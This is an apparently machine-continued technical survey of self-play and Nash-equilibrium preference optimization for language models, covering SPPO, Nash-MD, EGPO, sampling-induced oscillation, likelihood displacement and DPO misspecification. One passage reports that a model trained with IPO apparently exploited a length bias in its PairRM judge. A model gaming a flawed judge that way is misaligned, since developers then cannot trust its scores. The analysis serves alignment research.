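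Every policy in this run beats the one before it, because each update moves probability toward responses that do well against the current policy. But every policy from round 7 to round 12 narrowly loses to the starting policy. So a model can keep beating its predecessor without approaching an equilibrium.

This failure can occur even though the win rates and updates are exact and every response has its own adjustable, nonzero probability. A perfect learner can still cycle forever if its developer keeps the last policy instead of the average.

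### SPPO: a guarantee for the average

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply the multiplicative-weights update to language models. Their method, SPPO, samples responses from the current policy and minimizes the average of

L = ( ln [ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − η · P(y ≻ π_t | x) + ln Z(x) )²

Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. The loss is zero exactly when π is the multiplicative-weights update, so an exact learner would follow the path in the table.

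Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the duality gap of the equally weighted mixture of the policies from all T rounds. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the gap is at most a constant times 1/√T. In a symmetric game, the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. After round 12 in the example, the gap is about 0.15 for the last policy but only 0.02 for the mixture.

The idealizations enter in the first line of the proof, where Wu and colleagues assume that the model class contains the minimizer and conclude that the next policy is "exactly" the multiplicative-weights update, with the true win rates in the exponent. The rest of the proof is a result about games that Freund and Schapire proved in 1999. The proof then replaces an opponent's average win rate against the T policies with its win rate against their mixture, so the guarantee covers the mixture and not the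 last policy.

The constant is also large. With the best choice of η, the proof's bound on the gap after T rounds is roughly 2·√(L/T), where e^(−L) is the probability that the starting policy assigns to the strongest opposing response. For a long response, L could easily be 100. The bound would then take 40,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. After three rounds it would still be above 11, although the gap can never exceed 1.

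Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat version of Mistral-7B, for three rounds, with about 20,000 new prompts in each. For every prompt, they sampled five responses and used PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, to estimate how often each response beats the others. They kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They evaluated the single model from each round but did not evaluate the mixture.

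They also set η to 1,000, while the theorem requires a small step. In the three-response example, one exact step of that size from the starting policy would reduce the combined probability of A and B to less than one in ten million. They also replaced ln Z(x) with the constant η/2 to avoid estimating it. With this constant, a response that beats the current policy 80% of the time has a target log-ratio of 300, so the loss is lowest when its probability grows by a factor of about 10^130. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the judge ranks all responses in a consistent order, the right constant at this step size is close to η. Using η/2 in that case makes the target probabilities add up to far more than one, so even a tabular policy could not reach them. As with SPIN, the result of training depends on where each round stops.

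The results were still better than those of repeated DPO and of IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. Wu and colleagues trained both of these related methods in the same way as their own. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
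| Repeated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Repeated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

On six other benchmarks, SPPO's average score rose from 65.7 to 66.7 in the first round and 66.8 in the second, then fell to 66.4 in the third. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rose in all three rounds, from 68.4 to 70.3.

None of these benchmarks measures how close a model is to the equilibrium of SPPO's game, which depends on PairRM's preferences. When PairRM compared the models, newer models beat older ones under all three methods, even where AlpacaEval scores fell. IPO's third model also beat SPPO's. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited a preference for long responses in PairRM. If so, IPO did better at the game because of a flaw in the judge, and SPPO's higher scores on other benchmarks are not evidence that it came closer to equilibrium.

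Estimating win rates from fewer samples made little difference. When Wu and colleagues used only the two selected responses rather than all five, the third model's adjusted win rate was 28.3% instead of 28.5%. But they chose those two from the same five, so the test does not show that two samples per prompt would be enough.

### Nash-MD: a guarantee for the last policy

Munos and colleagues stop the circling by adding a KL penalty to the game. In the *regularized* game, a policy's payoff against an opponent is

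P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first pulls the current policy toward the reference and then takes a multiplicative-weights step against the result:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_mix) )

For tabular policies, their Theorem 1 bounds the distance to the regularized equilibrium π* after each round:

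KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance, and the second is the error added by taking steps of finite size. With a fixed η, the bound levels off at 2η/β. If η instead falls over time as 2/(β(t+2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T+1)), which is a last-iterate guarantee.

In the three-annotator example, a uniform reference keeps the equilibrium at one third each. With β = 0.1 and η = 6, each round of Nash-MD shrinks a small deviation from this equilibrium to about 46% of its previous size, whereas a round of plain multiplicative weights enlarges the same deviation by about 15%.

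The proof uses exact updates and exact win rates in its inequality (11):

KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_mix) + η · Σ_y [ π_mix(y) − π*(y) ] · P(y ≻ π_mix) + 2η²

This holds because π_next exactly maximizes the objective of the mirror-descent step, and the sum contains the true win rates. The proof then uses the facts that π_mix wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself and that π* has a payoff of at least one half against every policy in the regularized game. If the learner uses estimated win rates or stops early, extra error terms appear in this inequality, and the theorem does not bound how they accumulate over the rounds.

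The regularized equilibrium can also differ noticeably from the original one. Suppose the reference in the example gives A 60%, B 20% and C 20%, and β is 0.1. The regularized equilibrium then gives A about 47%, B 17% and C 35%. A policy that always answers C would beat it 55% of the time. A smaller β brings the two equilibria closer but weakens the bound. At β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound is 125,000/(T+1).

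Those experiments used a different algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts. Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step where Nash-MD solves an optimization problem exactly. It also mixes the current and reference policies token by token, which gives a different distribution from mixing the probabilities of whole responses. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this change to future work. The win rates came from a learned preference model.

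A larger model, PaLM 2, then compared the summaries. Models did best when trained against opponents that mixed the current policy with a modest share of the reference. With a 12.5% weight on the reference, the trained model won 59% of comparisons with a model trained by pure self-play and 84% with one trained only against the reference. This agrees with the idea behind Nash-MD, but Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they present the experiment as an illustration.

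The model trained only against the reference beat it 94% of the time, while the other trained models beat it 96% to 99% of the time. An exact best response to the reference should do at least as well as the others once the KL penalty is included. Perhaps training stopped well short of the best response, but differences in the penalty or between the two judges could also explain the result.

### Faster rates and noisy win rates

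Later methods improve on these guarantees. MPO approaches the regularized equilibrium at an exponential rate. COMAL, which Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues proposed in 2024, solves a series of regularized games and uses each solution as the reference for the next. ONPO uses an optimistic update, which anticipates the opponent's next policy.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) counteracts the circling by looking one step ahead. In each round, EGPO takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then uses those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. In the three-annotator example with η = 6 and no KL penalty, it would shrink a small deviation by about 12% per round instead of enlarging it by 15%.

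The table follows the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, except for COMAL, which they leave out. It ignores logarithmic factors, and a dash means their comparison gives no result. ONPO has a faster rate, but its guarantee covers only the average.

| Method | Game solved | Iterate | Rate after T rounds | Tolerance of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last | 1/T | — |
| SPPO | Original | Average | 1/√T | — |
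| MPO | Regularized | Last | (1+ηβ)^(−T) | — |
| MPO | Original | Last | Converges, no rate | — |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Converges, no rate | — |
| ONPO | Original | Average | 1/T | — |
| EGPO | Regularized | Last | (1−ηβ)^T | Converges to a floor proportional to the noise variance |
| EGPO | Original | Last | 1/T | Exact updates only |

The rates in the table leave out the number of possible responses, N, but the theorems for EGPO require η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1). With three responses and β = 0.1, a tenfold improvement in the main term takes about 160 rounds. With the 10^15 possible three-token responses of a typical language model, the same improvement would take more than 10^16 rounds. The rate is still exponential, but a real training run would produce almost none of the improvement.

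For the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium, the noise floor is 4σ²·ln(3N)/β, where σ² measures the variance of the estimated win rates. If each estimate comes from a single yes-or-no comparison, σ² can be as high as 1/4. With N = 3 responses and β = 0.1, the floor is then about 22, which is too high to be informative because a uniform policy is never more than 1.1 from any other. Averaging 1,000 comparisons for each estimate would lower the floor to about 0.02. The theorem also assumes that the errors average to zero, so it does not cover a judge with a consistent bias.

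Zhou and colleagues designed EGPO to narrow the gap between theory and practice. Nash-MD and SPPO must solve an optimization problem exactly in every round. EGPO needs only two gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss, and for tabular policies these steps match the theoretical update exactly. In simulations with tabular policies and exact updates, EGPO's duality gap fell at the exponential rate the theorem predicts. Nash-MD, with a fixed step size, leveled off at a higher value, consistent with its bound. Nash-MD-PG converged only when the KL penalty was large.

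The match does not hold for language models, because it requires sampling pairs of responses uniformly from all possible ones, nearly all of which would be meaningless text. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and allowed only the ten most likely tokens at each position. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for ten passes over a dataset of safety-related prompts. They used a second Gemma 2 model as the judge and defined its preferences as the true ones, so the judge is accurate, as in the theorem. For each method, they reported the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference. These may not include the final checkpoint.

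EGPO had the highest win rate against the reference, at up to 77%, followed by Nash-MD at 73%, MPO at 72% and Nash-MD-PG at 55%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51% to 53% of the time. Zhou and colleagues ran Nash-MD with their new form of the loss, so the larger gap between Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG supports the claim that a more faithful implementation helps.

The EGPO paper describes the judge's preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. That result is unusual, but the win rates still rank the methods consistently, with EGPO first, then MPO, then Nash-MD, and the reference last. Because these preferences don't form a circle, the experiment does not show whether EGPO prevents language models from circling.

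### When sampling causes oscillation or collapse

In practice, developers often change both the reference policy and the source of the training data between rounds. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the effects of these choices on an exact learner. They use the IPO loss because its minimizer has a simple formula for any preferences. With η as the inverse of the KL penalty, the update is

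π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp( η · P(y ≻ μ_t) )

Here α sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the latest model. A share λ of the opponent μ_t's responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. Setting both α and λ to 1 gives the exact SPPO update.

For rock-paper-scissors preferences with a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source, they prove that the policy oscillates around the equilibrium without converging if

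α² + a² · η² · λ² / 3 > 1

where a is the amount by which each winner's win rate exceeds one half. When the reference is always the latest model, α is 1, so any positive step size and share of current samples satisfy this condition. Smaller steps then slow the outward spiral but do not stop it. In the three-annotator example, a is 1/6, and with a fixed reference the oscillation starts only when ηλ exceeds about 10.4. With α = 0.9, it starts at about 4.5.

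They also prove that the policy converges from any starting point with full support, whatever the preferences, if

α + ηλ · ‖P − ½‖ / 2 < 1

The norm is the largest factor by which the table of win rates can stretch a vector, after one half is subtracted from every entry. It is about 0.29 in the example, so with a fixed reference the condition holds when ηλ is below about 6.9. Between 6.9 and 10.4, neither result shows whether every starting point leads to the equilibrium.

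These conditions suggest using a fixed reference, smaller steps, or more data from a fixed source. But more data from a fixed source means relying less on samples from the current policy, which make each round more informative in Kim and colleagues' analysis. The convergence condition is also very conservative for large response sets. Without more information about the preferences, the norm could be as large as half the number of responses, and the condition would then allow only tiny steps.

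Preferences without cycles can cause a different problem. Chen, He and colleagues consider ranked responses where the preference for a higher response over a lower one never weakens as the gap between their ranks grows. Bradley–Terry preferences are an example. If the reference is always the latest model, the top response eventually takes all the probability, as in the moving-reference loop of Kim and colleagues. If the reference moves only part of the way toward the latest model, other responses keep some probability, but their total probability can become very small when ηλ/(1−α) is large.

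Always giving the top response is an equilibrium of the original preference game, so the exact learner has solved that game, although Chen, He and colleagues call the result collapse. It is a failure only if the developers also wanted to keep some variety, in which case the objective needs a penalty that does not weaken as the reference moves.

Their experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored model responses on several qualities. For each prompt, they took four responses, picked a quality at random for each pair, and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. This gave 118 circular sets of preferences and 4,924 with a clear ranking. Picking qualities at random can create circles that no annotator expressed, so these numbers do not measure how common circles are in human preferences.

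They applied the exact update to each set for 3,000 rounds. On average, oscillations became stronger as α or ηλ increased, although some circular sets oscillated much more than others. In the sets with a clear ranking, higher values left almost all the probability on one response. A parallel analysis of DPO gave the same qualitative results.

These experiments show that the update can oscillate or collapse with preferences built from real ratings. They did not use a language model, so they don't show that either happens in real training. SPPO's three rounds would probably be too few to reveal circling. In the three-annotator example, the policy circled from the first round but did not lose to the starting policy until round 7.

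## What changes when a neural network replaces the table

Most convergence proofs for preference games assume a tabular policy. Zhou and colleagues, for example, analyze EGPO only for tabular policies and leave neural networks to future work. Such proofs omit two effects of shared parameters: a training step aimed at one response also changes the probabilities of others, and gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reach the best policy.

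### How a step on one response moves the others

A tabular policy typically stores a score s(y) for each response y and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(s(y)). Raising one score does not change the other scores. The other probabilities still shrink, because the total must be one, but their ratios to one another stay the same.

In a network, every score depends on the same parameters. A step that raises the score of response A moves the parameters along the gradient of that score, ∇s(A), and this also changes the score of response B:

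change in s(B) ≈ step size · ∇s(A) · ∇s(B)

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, raising A's score also raises B's. In a table, the scores of different responses share no parameters, so the dot product is zero.

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses. A judge has chosen one and rejected another, and nobody has compared the third with either. Each response's gradient has an overlap of 1 with itself. The overlap is 0.9 between the chosen and rejected responses' gradients, 0.6 between the chosen and third, and 0.2 between the rejected and third. These numbers are invented for illustration. One training step pushes the chosen response up one unit and the rejected response down one unit.

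| Response | Score change in a table | Probability in a table | Score change in the network | Probability in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | +1.0 | 0.665 | +0.1 | 0.316 |
| Rejected | −1.0 | 0.090 | −0.1 | 0.258 |
| Third | 0 | 0.245 | +0.4 | 0.426 |

In the network, the push against the rejected response cancels nine tenths of the push toward the chosen one. The unlabeled response's logit gains 0.6 from the push toward the chosen response and loses only 0.2 from the push against the rejected one. The chosen response's probability therefore falls from 0.333 to 0.316, and the unlabeled response's rises to 0.426. The DPO loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.60 with β = 1, because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which grew from 0 to 0.2.

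A smaller step would reduce the fall but not prevent it, because the chosen response gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average, which is 0.13 here. More training makes the problem worse. If the overlaps stay the same, the network needs ten of these steps to reach a margin of 2, which the table reaches in one. The two policies then have the same loss on this pair, but the table gives the chosen response 67%, while the network gives it 5% and puts nearly all the rest on the third response.

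Realizability holds in this example because the parameters can produce any set of three probabilities. But the data contain no comparison with the third response, so the loss doesn't determine its score. Training leaves that score unchanged in the table, but in the network it can shift the score by an amount that depends on the overlaps.

Self-play can supply the missing comparison, because a response with a probability of 43% will soon appear in a new batch. But the correction also affects other responses. If the judge prefers the chosen response to the third and the next step pushes those two apart, the chosen response rises to 36.9%, while the rejected one, which overlaps heavily with it, rises to 40.8%. Another step on the original pair puts the chosen response first, with 37%. In a table, the same three steps would bring it to 98%.

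The network learns more slowly than the table even when training compares every pair. Suppose training compares all three pairs equally often against a fixed opponent, using the squared error of the IPO loss. With constant overlaps, the table and the network eventually reach the same policy. All errors in the table's relative scores shrink at the same rate, but the network's most persistent error, roughly the chosen response's lead over the other two, shrinks about 36 times more slowly. Training could therefore appear to have plateaued while the network is still far from a target it can express.

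### Likelihood displacement

The same thing happens in language models, although their scores belong to tokens and the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it *likelihood displacement*. During DPO, the preferred response becomes less likely even as its margin over the rejected one grows. In one example from the paper, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces the effect to pairs of responses with similar internal representations, which correspond to the chosen and rejected responses in the example with an overlap of 0.9.

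The harm from displacement depends on where the probability goes. If the third response is a good paraphrase of the chosen one, the step in the example improves the policy, because the combined probability of the two good responses rises from 67% to 74%. If the third response is unsafe, the same step is a serious failure, even though the loss is identical.

The SPACE experiments found that the demonstrations' average reward fell in SPIN's first round. Displacement may also explain this fall, but so could overshooting. Repeating the measurement at λ = 1 would help to separate the two causes. At that setting, an exact tabular step reaches the target and raises the demonstrations' average log-probability, so a fall would suggest that shared parameters are the cause.

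Overlap also makes a language model useful, because it lets the network learn from one good answer to give others like it. A table learns nothing about prompts and responses that never appear in training, which for a language model is nearly all of them. Developers therefore can't eliminate interference by making all the overlaps zero without losing this ability, although they can avoid training on pairs that are too similar.

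### Why the game is no longer convex

Each player in the regularized preference game has a convex optimization problem when the variables are the policy's probabilities. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is linear in those probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so a 50–50 mixture of two policies has a payoff at least as high as the average of their payoffs.

Averaging two networks' parameters produces a third policy, not a mixture of the original two, and it may be worse than both. Gradient descent on the parameters can also stop where no small change helps, even though a much better policy exists. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call this the main difficulty of the parameterized setting and note that global convergence can't be guaranteed without further assumptions.

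Turning scores into probabilities breaks convexity even for a tabular policy. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the judge prefers A to B 75% of the time, the reference gives each 50%, and β is 0.1. At the regularized equilibrium, A has a probability of 92%. The table below compares two policies on the way to that equilibrium. The gap is the best opponent's payoff minus one half, and it equals half the duality gap. The gradient is how strongly training pushes A's score relative to B's.

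| Probability of A | Gap | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1% | 0.257 | 0.0009 |

The second policy has a gap four times as large, but its update is 66 times smaller. A learner that adjusts scores can therefore spend a long time on the flat part of the curve, a problem it would avoid by adjusting the probabilities directly.

### A convergence theorem for shared parameters

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play converges for policies with shared parameters, provided that the parameterization meets certain conditions. Their algorithm, *self-play policy gradient*, samples two responses to a prompt from the current policy, and a judge picks a winner w and a loser l. The parameters then move in the direction

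[ ∇ln π(w) − ∇ln π(l) ] · ( ½ − β · margin )

where the margin is the DPO margin without its factor β. This is the same kind of push as in the three-response example, and it weakens as the margin grows. Apart from a constant factor and a limit M on the size of the second term, it equals the gradient of IPO on fresh samples, known as *online IPO*. The theorem therefore concerns a method that developers can run on a language model.

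Its central assumption replaces convexity with an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

‖∇J‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m · gap

J is the policy's regularized loss against its current opponent, a copy of itself, and m is a positive constant. A large gap must therefore come with a large gradient, up to the slack ε_PL. The loss surface can curve in any way, as long as it isn't flat where the policy is bad.

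In the two-response example, the condition with no slack allows an m of at most 0.031 at the 50% policy, but only 0.0000017 at the 0.1% policy. A softmax table therefore satisfies the condition with a useful m only if something keeps its probabilities away from zero. The theorem permits a correction after each update, such as clipping, to do this, as long as the correction never increases the gap.

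With exact gradients and a small enough step size γ, the gap after t steps obeys

gap_t ≤ (1 − γm/2)^t · gap_0 + 3·ε_PL / (2m)

The first term shrinks exponentially, while the second remains no matter how long training runs. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the slack to function-approximation error, since the best policy a network can express may be worse than the best policy overall. Dividing by m magnifies the slack, so a slack of 0.001 allows a leftover gap of about 0.05 when m is 0.031. With the smaller m, the bound is useless.

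#### How strong the penalty must be

The theorem also requires βm ≥ G², where G bounds how much the policy can change for a given change in the parameters. Unlike in ordinary training, the target moves, because every update changes the opponent and therefore the best response. A strong KL penalty keeps the best response from moving faster than the policy can follow.

For two responses, this requirement means that β must be at least 1, because the largest possible m near the equilibrium is β/4 and G² is 1/4. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but it follows from the paper's definitions. At β = 1, the probability of a response that always beats its only alternative rises from 50% to just 62% at equilibrium, so the model could learn very little. Munos and colleagues used a β of 0.008 in their summarization experiments. For tables with more responses, Tiapkin and colleagues show that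 the required β also depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model.

The paper leaves open whether the condition is necessary or only an artifact of the proof. It is unnecessary in the two-response example, because the best response is the same against every opponent and small gradient steps converge for any positive β. With circular preferences, the best response depends on the opponent, so this argument no longer applies. The paper reports that the gap does not always fall steadily when β is small, so the concern is at least not purely theoretical.

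#### Why the batches grow

With sampled comparisons, the theorem uses smaller and smaller steps and a batch size that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Tiapkin and colleagues bound the gap after t steps, with high probability, by

κ²/t² + κM²/t² + G²M²/(βmt) + (ε_PL + ε_grad²)/m

Here κ is the ratio of the surface's greatest curvature to m, and ε_grad is the bias from limiting the gradient's size. The first term is the progress that exact gradients would give, the second is sampling noise, and the third comes from the moving best response.

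When the target is fixed, a learner can average out noise by taking smaller steps, because the damage from noise falls with the square of the step size while progress falls only in proportion to it. In self-play, noise also shifts the opponent, and the proof can bound this part of the damage only in proportion to the step size. In the bound, smaller steps then reduce progress and this damage by the same factor, so the theorem relies on larger batches instead. With a fixed batch size, the bound levels off above zero. A real run may do better, since this is an upper bound, but the argument gives one way noise could cause a plateau that a lower learning rate wouldn't remove.

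Because the batches grow, the number of comparisons increases faster than the number of steps. For a table with a single prompt, reducing the gap tenfold takes about 10 times as many steps and 100 times as many comparisons. For the broader class of policies in the theorem, it takes about 100 times as many steps and 10,000 times as many comparisons.

#### Whether a language model meets the conditions

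Tiapkin and colleagues verify their conditions for single-prompt softmax tables and for a broader class, *Fisher-nondegenerate compatible parameterizations*. "Nondegenerate" means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the policy by at least some minimum amount. "Compatible" means, roughly, that the gradients of the log-probabilities can be combined to approximate how much better each response is than average.

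A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is degenerate. Its attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so doubling one and halving the other changes the parameters without changing any output. Tiapkin and colleagues trained their language model with LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices to each frozen weight matrix and so has the same redundancy. This redundancy alone does not rule out the PL condition, so a transformer might still satisfy it. But the paper's verification does not cover transformers, and the theorem does not establish whether any real language model has an m large enough for the guarantee to be useful.

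#### A second anchor

Tiapkin and colleagues avoid the need for a large β by adding a second KL penalty that keeps the policy near a recent version of itself. The total penalty weight is then β(1 + 1/η), which a small η can make as large as the theorem requires. Self-play approximately solves this easier game, the solution becomes the new reference policy for the second penalty, and the process repeats. The limit is still the equilibrium of the original regularized game, because the second penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing.

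The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + η/2 per outer round, down to a floor set by how accurately each inner game is solved. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, η can be at most 1/9, so the bound takes at least 43 outer rounds to fall tenfold. Each round is a separate training run. The slack from the PL condition also remains.

The practical version, *Nash Prox*, merges the two loops. Its second anchor is a network whose parameters are a running average of the trained network's past parameters. Averaging parameters doesn't average policies, so the theorem doesn't cover this version.

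### Tables and networks in experiments

Simple games give the most direct comparisons. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of learning matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. In *fictitious play*, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average past behavior. Neural fictitious self-play replaces the calculations with networks. Fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while the neural version took more than 3,000. On rock-paper-scissors, the neural version took more than 10,000.

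Some slowdown is expected in a game with a single decision and two options, because a network can't benefit there from sharing what it learns across situations. But the comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect, because the two methods also find best responses differently. Fictitious play computes them exactly, whereas the neural version learns them from sampled games through deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. On a 4×4 version of the board game Othello, the neural method failed to approach an equilibrium. It succeeded when Zhang and colleagues kept nearly the same network but found best responses by simulating future moves. Q-learning was therefore probably the main obstacle, at least in that game.

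Sharing can also make a network converge faster than a table. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) studies *Markov potential games*, in which a single function gives the effect of any player's policy change on that player's own reward. In its cooperative experiment, two, three or five agents, each in one of two states, earn a shared reward that is larger when more of them are in the same state. With exact gradients and plain policy gradient, networks converged faster than tables and reached a higher total reward.

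With five agents there are 32 joint states, and a table must learn what to do in each one separately. The table's gradient for an action is proportional to the action's current probability and to how often its state occurs, so rare actions and states learn slowly. *Natural policy gradient* removes both factors, and in a table it becomes a multiplicative-weights update. Tables trained this way ended with the highest total reward in the experiment. The networks had therefore outperformed only tables trained with a slow update rule, and a better rule helped the table more than sharing what it learned across states helped the network. Because the agents all have the same objective, the experiment doesn't test how networks behave in games where the players' interests conflict and policies can cycle.

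In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested networks in such games on a much larger scale. They prove that a method without networks converges. The method repeatedly solves a regularized game and uses the solution as the next reference, and every round brings the strategies strictly closer to an equilibrium. They explain why NashPG, the network version, lacks this guarantee. The proof assumes that an equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, which may not be true. NashPG also applies the KL penalty to individual decisions instead of whole strategies, and it gives each regularized game only a limited number of updates.

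NashPG nevertheless showed no divergence in any of seven games, which ranged from Kuhn poker, with 12 distinguishable situations, to no-limit Texas hold'em, with more than 10^20. In the four smallest games, Yu and colleagues could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win, and training with NashPG reduced this amount to a low level. In the three largest, they had to train another network as the opponent, which gives only a lower bound on how much a perfect opponent would win. Most runs used 250,000 updates, so they are weak evidence of what a few rounds of language-model training can achieve. Every competing method also used networks, so we can't tell from the results how much better or worse a table would have done.

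Two of their findings bear on the theory. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, sampling noise disrupted convergence when the penalty was too weak, which is consistent with the theorem's requirement of a strong penalty. They also took R-NaD, an earlier method with a similar outer loop, and replaced its specialized update with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. This could hurt performance in the smallest games but helped substantially in larger ones. Following the theory closely seems to matter most when training is already stable, while well-tested stabilizing techniques seem to matter more as the problem grows.

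Tiapkin and colleagues tested neural networks on synthetic preference games in which the prompt is a random matrix that determines the win rates, so the policy has to generalize across prompts. Nash Prox reached the smallest average gap over 25 runs. The gaps of the other methods, including online IPO, did not fall steadily. EGPO's extra step did not stabilize the network, although EGPO had converged at a steady exponential rate in the tabular simulations of Zhou and colleagues. Those simulations used different games, and their updates were exact, so sampling noise may explain part of the difference.

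Online DPO diverged on these problems, as one might expect, since it was not built for circular preferences, but it did well on a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with online DPO, online IPO and Nash Prox, and used a larger Gemma model to compare the responses. All three methods beat the starting model in 93% to 94% of comparisons, and online DPO beat online IPO in 53%. Online DPO may have done better here because the synthetic problems rule out Bradley–Terry preferences by design, while the judge used in training may have ranked responses almost consistently. Tiapkin and colleagues left out EGPO and Nash-MD because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours.

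Nash Prox beat online DPO 53% of the time and online IPO 56% of the time. The main difference between Nash Prox and online IPO is the second anchor, so the anchor probably helps in a real network as well. Nobody measured the language model's distance from the equilibrium, so it is unclear whether the anchor helps by bringing the policy closer to it.

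## When the best policy lies outside the model class

A network with shared parameters can learn slowly and change the probabilities of the wrong responses even when it can express its target policy. But there may be no setting of the parameters that produces the target, and then even unlimited data and exact minimization of the loss can't reach it. Exact minimization instead gives the available policy with the lowest loss, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

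### DPO as a weighted projection

Any policy defines an implicit reward for each response, β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and DPO fits these implicit rewards to the judge's preferences. A tabular policy can produce any rewards, but a network with d parameters can only produce rewards on a surface of at most d dimensions, inside a space that has one dimension for every possible prompt-response pair.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the point on this surface that minimizes

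Σ n(A,B) · KL( judge's win rate of A over B ‖ model's win rate of A over B )

The sum runs over all pairs of responses, and n(A,B) is the number of comparisons between A and B in the data. The result assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the surface contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO gives more weight to the pairs compared most often. The sum doesn't measure how much reward the resulting policy earns.

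### One parameter, three responses

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. (Their paper uses 2, 3 and 1, but subtracting one from each leaves all preferences unchanged.) The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1.00.

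This policy always ranks response 3 between the other two, although response 3 is the worst. Its best ranking puts response 2 first, which requires a negative θ. But suppose the data only compare responses 1 and 3. The judge prefers response 1, so DPO raises θ until βθ equals the true reward difference of 1, which gives θ = 0.5 when β = 2. The probability of response 2, the best response, then falls from 33% to 19%, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. The policy also ranks response 1 above response 2, the reverse of the judge's preference.

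Response 2 loses probability because it shares a parameter with response 1. Likelihood displacement has a similar cause, but here the loss is at its exact minimum, so further training would not restore response 2's probability.

The table gives results for β = 1. The first two rows of DPO results match those in the paper, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Policy | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
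|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1 with 3, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, only comparisons of 1 with 2 | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Best policy in the class, including the KL penalty | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Target without the restriction | — | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.58 |

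Every row has the same judge and model class. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO makes the policy worse than it was at the start whenever the pair of 1 and 3 appears in the data more than about 3.6 times as often as each other pair.

This failure occurs even though the reference policy has good coverage. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of three. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that such coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. But the failure does require an unbalanced dataset. If the developers sampled both responses in each pair from this reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy.

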